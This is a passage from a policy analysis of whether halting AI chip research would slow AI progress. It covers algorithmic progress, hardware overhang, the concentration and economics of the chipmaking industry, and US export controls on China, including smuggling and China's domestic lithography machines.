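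The hardware needed for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled in speed each year. If that continues, the median requirement will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and a cap below that level might then slow progress. Halting research on better chips would still not slow it, at least at large companies, because OpenAI alone was already using more than a thousand times as much hardware at the end of 2025.

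### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do AI research would change these estimates, though researchers disagree about whether they would raise or lower them. If such systems raised algorithmic progress to 50 times a year, the top of Ho's range, a hundredfold gain would take just over a year at constant spending. Freezing hardware would delay that gain by less than six weeks.

Whether progress could accelerate in this way depends partly on the returns to research. If doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, each improvement makes the AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. Ho shows that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. He thinks they don't account for how much past progress depended on larger training runs, and he doubts that AI researchers could get very far without more compute. If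 he is right, a hardware halt would slow AI more, because it would restrict both experiments and the number of AI researchers a lab could run on a given budget.

Coordination could be another limit. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the need to divide work among millions of virtual researchers and recombine their results could slow progress even after research is fully automated. The same index includes some evidence that AI is already helping engineers. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This measures engineering output, which may rise faster than the rate of useful discoveries.

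Automated research would also make a late halt less useful. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. Once a model could do AI research by itself, someone could use it on existing chips to improve algorithms without any large training run.

### Smaller hidden data centres

Scher and colleagues' other reason for restricting chip research is that efficient chips make an illegal data centre easier to hide. This reason does not depend on how much a halt would slow AI.

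Suppose a hidden site draws 10 megawatts, about as much as 8,000 American homes. If chips become 1.3 times as efficient each year, the same computation would need about 0.7 megawatts after ten years, about as much as 600 homes. The building could also be smaller, because it would hold fewer than 300 chips instead of about 4,000. These counts assume that each chip uses about 1,000 watts and that the site draws 2.5 watts in total for each watt the chips use, Epoch AI's allowance for cooling, networking and other equipment.

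The result is sensitive to the rate of efficiency improvement, which Epoch AI describes both as roughly 40% a year and as a doubling every 2.7 years, or about 30% a year. At 40% a year, the site would need only about 0.35 megawatts after a decade. Its operators would benefit only if they could obtain the new chips, and the draft treaty would have inspectors track those chips from the factory. A later section covers the detection of hidden sites.

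Better algorithms would shrink an illegal training site much faster. If their efficiency tripled every year for ten years, reaching the same capability would take about one 59,000th of the computation. Even without better chips, the site's load would fall from 10 megawatts to about 170 watts, less than a single AI chip uses today. Nobody knows whether algorithms could improve that fast for that long, but a halt on hardware research would do little to keep illegal training visible unless governments also slowed algorithmic research.

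### Is faster hardware desirable?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), written before the current boom in AI chips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He thought it would bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Developers with plenty of computing power could also succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built. Cheap hardware would help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected those to be less careful about safety.

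Bostrom saw some advantages in better hardware. A faster transition might make it more likely that one authority ended up in control, which could prevent conflict between rival AI projects. Better hardware had also made the internet possible, and with it much of the discussion of AI risk, but he thought existing computers were probably good enough for that discussion to continue.

His conclusion assumes an impersonal view of ethics, in which a good future counts equally no matter who lives in it. A person-affecting view, which gives priority to people already alive, favours speed, because many of them will die in the coming decades and advanced technology might save them. According to the summary, however, once people have a reasonable chance of living much longer, they also have more to lose from a catastrophe, so even someone who holds this view should be careful about trading safety for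 speed.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same summary, doubted that anyone can tell when hardware is good enough; people in the 1800s might have thought they had enough machines. She also questioned Bostrom's assumption that waiting is fairly safe. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations among roughly 10²² stars, so something may usually stop civilisations from spreading through space. A runaway AI that colonised the universe would be visible, so the obstacle may be some other danger that comes before AI. If so, delaying AI could leave humanity exposed to that danger for longer. The argument is speculative, since the obstacle may lie in the past, for example in the origin of life.

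Bostrom also worried about **hardware overhang**, the build-up of unused computing power that critics of pauses warn about. A new method could spread across all that hardware at once, causing capabilities to jump. Some people conclude it is safer to keep building the largest possible systems, so that change comes gradually.

The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* disputes the overhang argument for racing ahead. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might discover algorithms or chip designs that let thousands of faster copies run soon afterwards, so racing ahead would not guarantee gradual change. Training a model also takes much more hardware than running it, and when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. The page also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to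 justify moving quickly, then rushed to build much more computing hardware, which would enlarge any overhang.

The overhang argument is strongest against a ban on training that lets chips keep improving. If computation per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, a dollar would buy 7.3 times as much after five years. A halt on hardware research would prevent that increase, so people who fear an overhang have a reason to add such a halt to any training ban. Some overhang would still build up, because factories would keep making chips of existing designs. Researchers could also store up ideas for better chips, but turning those ideas into products would take years of design and factory work, so a sudden jump in hardware would be unlikely.

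### Benefits forgone

Some of the harm from a halt would fall on people who use AI for medicine and science. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts research on applications such as drug discovery, but laboratories doing that work would still have to use chips that had stopped improving. At the recent rate of progress, a calculation that costs $100 today would cost about $14 in five years. Under a halt, it would stay near $100 unless competition lowered prices.

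Better algorithms would make up for some of this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Most of that decline would continue under a halt that covered only hardware. However, if the halt delayed AI by a year, any treatments that depend on more capable systems could be delayed by a year too, and some patients would die before receiving them.

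The effect on energy use depends on how buyers respond. A hospital that runs the same diagnostic model every day needs a fixed amount of computation, so without better chips it would miss out on lower electricity bills. For AI companies, however, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the gains in efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the electricity used per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have risen at about the same pace. If these companies kept the same budgets during a halt, they would use about as much electricity as without one but get less computation from it.

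AI could also save energy elsewhere, for example by better controlling heating, cooling and power grids. Ostrovsky notes that many of these savings would come from older kinds of machine learning rather than the large language models that now drive demand for chips. A halt would probably reduce these savings only a little, but have a larger effect on savings that depend on new scientific discoveries.

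## Do the cost and concentration of chipmaking make it easy to restrict?

Governments could halt chip research only if they could reach the people doing it. Chipmaking looks easier to reach than most industries because its leading factories are huge, expensive and few. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on technology, turns that observation into a chain of reasoning:

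1. Some kinds of AI need enormous amounts of compute.
2. That much compute requires ever better chips, and better chips require ever costlier factories.
3. Few companies can afford such factories, and governments can easily find and regulate them.
4. Governments could therefore slow AI by regulating chip factories.

Gwern was thinking mainly of whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. Estimates of the computing speed it would need ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. He thought slower hardware would hold back emulation more than AI designed from scratch, which might need less compute if researchers found good enough methods. He asked only whether regulation could work, not whether it would be a good idea.

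AI developers have since made far more progress with machine learning than with emulation. Machine learning also needs a great deal of compute, so the first premise holds, but it isn't enough to support the essay's conclusion. If budgets keep growing and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, freezing chip technology would delay AI by only a few months.

Gwern argued that Moore's law had held for decades without anyone trying to stop it, so its persistence did not show that it was unstoppable. Governments had instead subsidised chip research throughout, and they still do. According to the 2023 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training, plus a tax credit worth an estimated $24.5 billion.

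### The rising cost of a factory

Gwern's figures show the cost of chip factories growing more slowly than Rock's law, which holds that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years. He had thought a leading factory might cost more than $100 billion by the 2020s or 2030s. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and his updated page gives more than $32 billion for the process TSMC plans for 2028. That is a doubling roughly every seven years, before adjusting for inflation. At the pace of Rock's law, the cost would reach about $270 billion by 2028. The comparison is rough because the factories differ in size and owner.

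The machines inside have also become more expensive. A lithography machine cost $40 million in 2009, according to the essay. A standard EUV machine now costs more than $200 million, and the newest type, High-NA, costs close to $400 million. But in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's managers say that their latest standard EUV model processes 220 wafers an hour instead of 160, and that they raised the price to match. A factory therefore pays about as much for the machine per wafer as before.

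Some analysts quoted in the essay expected costs to end Moore's law without government intervention. One predicted that the law would stop driving mass production from 2014, and economic models put the slowdown between 2015 and 2025. These forecasts were partly right, since the cost of a transistor levelled off around 2012. But companies kept building factories for denser chips. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, its 2-nanometre process entered mass production in the last quarter of that year, and a denser one, A14, is due in 2028.

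TSMC could afford this because its sales grew faster than its costs. A factory it built around 2012 cost $9.3 billion, about two-thirds of its 2010 revenue. The $32 billion planned for 2028 is about a quarter of its 2025 revenue. High costs keep new competitors out, as Gwern expected, but they burden TSMC less than they did when he wrote.

Doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. A state advancing alone would therefore need a very large workforce as well as a factory. Their measure covers only density, so it misses gains in AI chips from better circuit design, lower-precision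 arithmetic and faster memory.

Current budgets show how much money is involved:

| Company | Research | Other spending and income |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | About $7.9 billion in 2025 | $60–64 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 |
| ASML | €4.7 billion in 2025 | Sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 |
| Nvidia | Part of $9.2 billion in operating expenses, August to October 2026 | Net income of $65.3 billion in the same quarter |

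The research figures come from TSMC's accounts, converted from Taiwan dollars, and from ASML's *2025 Annual Report*. Nvidia's summary of its results does not separate research from sales and administration. Gwern puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, at $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars. TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026 is about twice that. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that 70% to 80% of the money will go to leading-edge processes and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing and related work.

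### Few companies at each stage

Gwern counted fewer than 14 companies that did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Even fewer now make the most advanced chips. The 2023 Stanford review reported that factories in Taiwan, most of them TSMC's, made over 90% of them. TSMC calculates that it earned 40% of the foundry industry's revenue in 2025, up from 34% a year earlier. It defines that industry broadly, to include packaging, testing and companies that make their own chips, but not memory.

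| Stage | Main suppliers | Could a limit on research reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of it | Partly. Governments could block new versions, but engineers could keep using old ones |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and many others | Poorly. Design teams need little more than offices and software |
| EUV machines | ASML makes all of them | Well, if the Dutch government agreed |
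| Advanced processors | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Well. Engineers must test new processes in a factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it | Well, for the same reason |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and several specialist companies | Fairly well. More companies can do the work |

Regulators have little control over chip design, but they could partly make up for this by regulating manufacturing. A design team can finish a faster processor in secret, but it still needs a foundry to make it. A government could forbid foundries to accept any AI chip that outperforms existing ones, which would limit production but leave designers free to keep working. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, so inspectors would have many designs to check, though only a small share of them would be AI processors.

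Concentration can also be less of an obstacle than it looks, because a supplier with a large market share may still be replaceable. In 1993 an explosion shut down a Japanese plant that supplied most of the world's output of a resin used to package memory chips. The average price large buyers paid for memory rose from $37 in May to $55. But according to an analyst quoted in the essay, the industry found plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week. Nobody could replace an EUV machine that quickly.

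The industry is also spreading geographically, even as TSMC's share grows. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024 and plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan. Each new site gives another government some power over advanced production, so a limit would need that government's cooperation too. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed. China's effort to build its own chipmaking tools is the main reason to take this warning seriously.

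Gwern thinks it is implausible that regulation would push chipmaking into small, hidden workshops, as bans have done with drug making. A drug maker can cook methamphetamine in a bathroom, but a chip factory can draw 60 megawatts of power and needs clean rooms and large amounts of very pure water. If regulation did force companies into smaller factories, they would lose economies of scale, and progress would slow anyway.

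These savings arise partly because engineers learn to waste fewer wafers and run their machines faster as they make more chips. Researchers have found the same pattern, called the **experience curve**, in more than 60 product areas. Halting research but not production would therefore not stop all improvement. Whoever wrote the rules would have to decide whether reducing the number of faulty chips counts as research.

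Gwern also argued that an interruption could have lasting effects. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives. The storage company Backblaze had been paying about four cents per gigabyte and did not get that price again until September 2013. Prices did not return to their old trend, although a critic of the essay had expected them to because research had continued during the floods. Gwern had forecast that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33.

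Mergers contributed along with the floods. They had cut the hard-drive industry to three manufacturers, which had less reason to compete on price. The case suggests that a temporary cap on chip production could keep prices high long after it ended. It is weaker evidence about a halt on research, because the drive makers kept doing research throughout.

### University laboratories and factory development

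Research is also harder to restrict when it is far from a finished product, because early-stage work is cheap and dispersed. Physicists in many countries look for materials that might replace silicon, and publish their findings. Since 2013, more than 400 professors and 5,200 students have joined the research centres that one company, TSMC, runs jointly with four Taiwanese universities. TSMC also works with over 30 institutions abroad, including MIT, Stanford and the University of Tokyo. A ban on this research would have to cover thousands of people and restrict ordinary work in physics and chemistry, to prevent chips that might be ten years away or might never work.

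TSMC's researchers also do some of this work. In 2025 they presented transistors made from carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, and from sheets of material only a few atoms thick. The company expects its long-term transistor projects to take eight to ten years.

Process development costs far more than laboratory research and happens in far fewer places. Engineers must run wafers through hundreds of steps on the same machines that will later make the product, changing one step at a time and measuring the result. They keep most of what they learn secret. TSMC's employees registered more than 650,000 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025. A regulator would have to deal with only a few companies, and a laboratory discovery cannot become a mass-produced chip without their equipment.

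Even some university research depends on these factories. TSMC lets professors try out circuit designs on its production lines and in 2025 extended the programme to its 7-nanometre process. Governments could stop that access with an order to one company. The order would prevent professors from testing advanced designs in silicon, but not from simulating or publishing them.

A limit on process development alone would therefore be much easier to enforce than a ban on all hardware research, and it would leave most academic science alone. But it would miss improvements in circuit design. Stanford's researchers hope to make such improvements easier by letting software developers add small custom circuits to an existing chip instead of designing a whole one. If they succeed, more people will be able to do useful chip research on small budgets, and regulators will find design even harder to control.

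### How AI revenue pays for research

The Stanford review attributes Moore's law to a cycle in which better chips brought in more revenue, which paid for the next generation. AI now drives much of that cycle. AI companies and cloud providers buy processors from Nvidia, Nvidia pays TSMC to make them, and TSMC buys machines from ASML. Each company spends part of its income on research.

TSMC's research budget is about 7% of its revenue, so it grows as sales grow. TSMC expected its revenue in dollars to rise by about 44% in 2026, according to *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. At 7% of revenue, the research budget would then be about $12 billion, up from $7.9 billion in 2025. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, servers and PCs, provided 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 58% in 2025. ASML (2026)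 reported record orders in January 2026 and said the main reason was its customers' stronger confidence in AI demand.

A country that kept developing chips in defiance of an agreement would have trouble reproducing this cycle. Gwern quotes a 2003 report in which the American senator Joseph Lieberman dismissed the idea of a government-owned factory for military chips as expensive and likely to fall behind within a generation or two. A rogue factory would face a similar difficulty if other countries refused to buy its chips. A large state might still pay for one for security reasons, and a big domestic market would lower the cost.

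The same revenue gives the industry a strong reason to resist limits. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. A production cap could leave Nvidia owing suppliers for chips it was not allowed to sell. A halt on research alone would do less damage, because suppliers could still fill orders for existing designs, but it would put commitments for future products at risk.

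Investors also have a large stake. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. If a government proposed to stop chip research, shareholders and pension funds would probably expect lower profits and complain to politicians. A long slump in sales could also slow research without any treaty, by shrinking the revenue that funds it.

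### Who would lose from a halt, and who might profit

ASML would have a lot to lose from a halt on research. It could still sell machines for new factories, but chipmakers would have less reason to replace the ones they own, and it could no longer raise prices by offering better models. The loss would spread to its 5,100 suppliers and affect customers in several countries. Tom's Hardware reports that, by number of machines, 33% of ASML's 2025 sales went to China, 25% to South Korea, 22% to Taiwan and 12% to the United States. Chinese customers bought older types of machine for less advanced chips.

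The effect on chipmakers is less clear, because they could stop paying for research and keep selling what they already make. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned only 8% of its wafer revenue from its newest process, 2-nanometre, and 71% from the three before it, so many of its customers evidently do not need the latest technology. If TSMC had spent nothing on research in 2025, it could have lost about 11% of its gross profit (revenue minus production costs) and still made the same operating profit.

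The figure for Nvidia is almost the same. Its operating expenses in the quarter to October were about 11% of its gross profit. Halting research would save less than that, because those expenses also include sales and administration. A halt would therefore raise either company's profit only if it lost few sales as a result.

They might keep those sales for a few years while demand exceeded supply. The memory shortage of 2026 shows that companies can charge more for existing technology when customers cannot get enough of it. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC expected the shortage and higher prices to hold back smartphone sales in 2026.

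Over a longer period, a fixed product would become less profitable. Customers would keep their chips until they wore out, and competitors would catch up. Intel or Samsung could try to match TSMC's best process while TSMC stood still, unless the rules counted their work as prohibited research too. In that case, the rules would protect TSMC's lead, and its rivals would have good reason to object.

Cloud companies have mixed interests. The largest of them own most of the world's AI compute, and its value falls whenever a better chip appears. A halt would slow that loss, but each further expansion would take more chips and electricity than it would with better chips.

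Phone makers might welcome a cap on AI chip production, because it would free up memory chips for their products. They would probably be less receptive to a halt to chip research, since they use many of the same manufacturing processes.

Even a company that expected to profit from a general halt would not want to stop alone, because its competitors would take its customers. Competition law also generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to stop improving their products. So governments would have to impose the halt in every country with a leading company.

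### Would chipmaking countries agree?

Critics of Gwern's essay accepted that chip factories were easy to find, but doubted that the governments in charge would ever want to restrict them. They thought his argument failed on this point, and cited the slow progress of agreements on carbon emissions. They argued that if some countries outlawed better chips, others would see a chance to get ahead, and that if some banned imports of better chips, others would gain by using them.

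Gwern was also doubtful, at least about China. He called its agreement a remote possibility because its government depended on economic growth, large chip companies would have enough influence to defeat a deal, and officials saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against them. He expected some of these attitudes to change by 2040. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had proposed a moratorium on faster computers before Gwern wrote, but later decided that nobody could restrict hardware effectively.

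In the discussion that followed, Gwern defended his argument by comparing chips with nuclear weapons. In the 1940s many people thought that most capable countries would eventually build the bomb, yet only a handful did. He argued that stopping Moore's law should be easier still, because a country defying a nuclear agreement needed only to copy a weapon from 1945, while one continuing Moore's law would have to keep surpassing the world's best chips. The nuclear equivalent would be North Korea doubling the power of its bombs about every 18 months, which would soon require it to design bombs larger than any the United States or Russia ever built.

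He added that no rogue state had gone beyond basic atomic bombs. That became doubtful in 2017, when North Korea tested what it said was a hydrogen bomb. His broader claim has held up better, because no newcomer has surpassed American and Russian weapons.

One critic replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been much easier for the leading powers to accept than a halt on chip research would be. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, but a halt would require the leading countries to give up their advantage.

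The reply is persuasive about agreement, but it does not refute all of Gwern's argument. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all stopped, a small country outside the agreement probably could not continue without them. China might be able to, given enough time and money. The closest chipmaking equivalent of the nuclear treaty would let the leading countries keep improving their own chips while denying the technology to others. The United States and its allies have been trying a version of that against China since 2022.

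## What have export controls done to chip development?

The American export controls on China cover both the best AI chips and the machines that make them. They are the largest attempt so far to limit AI hardware, but unlike a joint halt, they restrict only one side. They do not need China's consent and offer it nothing in return, so Chinese companies gain by evading the rules or building their own supply chain. The record is therefore good evidence of how well governments can withhold hardware from a country that wants it, but weaker evidence of whether rivals would agree to halt development together.

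Ansari identifies a weakness in export controls that a treaty could share. The controls depend on officials being able to find out how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when someone in a third country passes it on, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent computing elsewhere, but they provide no means of doing any of this.

### How the rules define restricted chips and tools

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

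The October 2022 rule restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, which brought those chips under the controls. It also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead.

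Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP just under 2,400 but fast memory that made it useful for running finished models. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later.

The export rules on chipmaking tools depend partly on which factory will use them, and are strictest for factories making "advanced-node" chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* defines these as processors below the 16/14-nanometre nodes, working memory below 18 nanometres, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. This leaves a loophole, because a company can buy some of the same machines to make older chips and later use them to make newer ones.

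The United States also claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that authority to more chipmaking tools and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch government has its own restrictions on ASML's most advanced machines and has never let the company ship an EUV machine to China.

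### Licensed sales and rented computing

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the rules for some chips. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

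The conditions mainly protect American buyers. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users to keep out prohibited ones.

Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, reported that the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies by 11 May. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and an MI325X is somewhat faster, so the approved chips equal at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

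The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The department added some buyers to its list only after the bureau had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster. It is unclear how many chips arrived. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and in November it said they had stopped.

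Chinese companies could also buy or rent chips abroad. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences too. Some exporters may have thought otherwise, because the government had said it would not enforce the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden-era rule on AI chips and models. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, although Trump administration officials disputed whether this loophole had existed.

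Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then required a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Data centres already serving these companies must obtain a licence within 90 days. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Unless the buyer is American, exporters also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on to China.

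The cutoff is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). At half their peak 8-bit speed, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days and match the computation used for DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. A Chinese company renting slightly less than the cutoff could therefore exceed the ceiling on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose. However, the rule would make it much harder to rent enough hardware for the largest models.

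### Bills in Congress and pressure on allies

Some members of Congress want to give the Commerce Department less freedom to approve sales. In July 2026, senators planned to add three bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Two of them are the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen controls on AI chips, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Supporters of the Chip Security Act see this requirement as a defence against smuggling, according to the Select Committee on China's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*.

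The third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking tools. As introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would ban sales to China of all immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, whatever their performance. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt. Engineers could no longer service machines at advanced Chinese factories or at those of named companies such as Huawei and Hua Hong. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, extendable once by up to 90 days. If they did not, the United States would control their companies' exports itself. The law would expire after five years.

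Supporters of the bill say that differences between American and allied controls let China keep advancing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says Japanese and Dutch suppliers sold Chinese chipmakers hundreds of older DUV machines, which the chipmakers used to produce advanced processors. It argues that the machines need constant servicing by their makers' engineers, so ending that service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

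Even a limit aimed at a shared rival has divided the countries that would enforce it. The Dutch government says it should decide what Dutch companies export. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation. In December 2025, the United States and partners including Japan and South Korea signed Pax Silica, a declaration on secure AI supply chains, but it does not oblige the partners to match American export rules.

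In early December, ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported that Congress could vote on the MATCH Act within days, but Senator Ruben Gallego called the bill too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027. Congress has left popular chip bills out of the defence bill before. MeriTalk reported that the previous year's version omitted the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers sell to American companies before foreign ones.

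### How many chips China makes and smuggles

China still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia sells. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C performs 16-bit calculations about four-fifths as fast as an H100 and about a third as fast as a B200. The planned output would therefore have about as much computing power as 480,000 H100s. The American chips approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 had almost twice that much in total.

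Some of Huawei's earlier chip supply came from abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used other companies to obtain more than two million pieces of silicon that TSMC made for Ascend processors. Counts of finished Ascend chips may therefore overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers must work from court cases, market listings and interviews with traders.

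One recent case suggests that a single intermediary can move large quantities of chips. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for Chinese companies, according to newspaper reports cited by Inquisitr. The company is accused of using subsidiaries to send hundreds of thousands of processors to China. Those figures may overlap, and some of the orders may not have been delivered. ABC News reported that on 8 December the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive working for Megaspeed had conspired with others to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China.

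### Effects on research

None of these rules bans research on better chips, but they have changed what some engineers work on. Nvidia's engineers spent time designing slower chips for China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make up for the slow connections between those chips.

The controls come closest to limiting research when designers need another company's equipment. Under American rules, foundries must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Chinese designers will therefore find it harder to get a fast processor made by a foreign foundry.

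The MATCH Act could also discourage joint research. Its list of restricted facilities includes those of any company that has a joint research agreement with a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools. A chipmaker that helped such a toolmaker test a new machine could therefore lose foreign equipment and servicing at its own factories.

Controls could slow Western research too, by reducing the sales that pay for it. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act threatened €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China. ASML spent about 14% of its 2025 sales on research. If it kept spending that share and found no other buyers, it would spend €0.7–1 billion less on research each year. But Morningstar thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of the affected machines elsewhere, so the reduction would probably be much smaller.

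### China's lithography machines

In immersion DUV, water between the lens and the wafer lets the machine print finer patterns. One exposure can print features for 28-nanometre chips. Manufacturers can reach 7 nanometres by printing a layer in several passes, but fewer of the chips work and the patterns are harder to align. Chinese chipmakers depend on this method for their most advanced processors because China cannot import EUV machines.

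In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai began mass-producing immersion DUV lithography machines. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines that year. Some critical parts still come from Japan. Chipmakers may need months to test the machines after delivery before using them in production.

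China has begun producing immersion DUV lithography machines earlier than forecast. Only a month before the news, the AI Futures Project, a research group, had put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year is still a very small output, and the Chinese models trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards "limited commercial deployment". But in building five working machines, China has already solved many of the problems that led the forecasters to expect a long wait.

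| | China | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines, 2026 | About 5 | 130 |
| Immersion DUV machines, 2027 | About 20 | About 170, if output rises with planned capacity |
| EUV machines | Prototype that has made no chips | 48 sold in 2025 |

If both sides meet these plans, China's output will rise from 4% to 12% of ASML's in a year, but the gap will still widen from 125 machines to about 150.

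China is much further from making EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that the prototype had not yet produced any.

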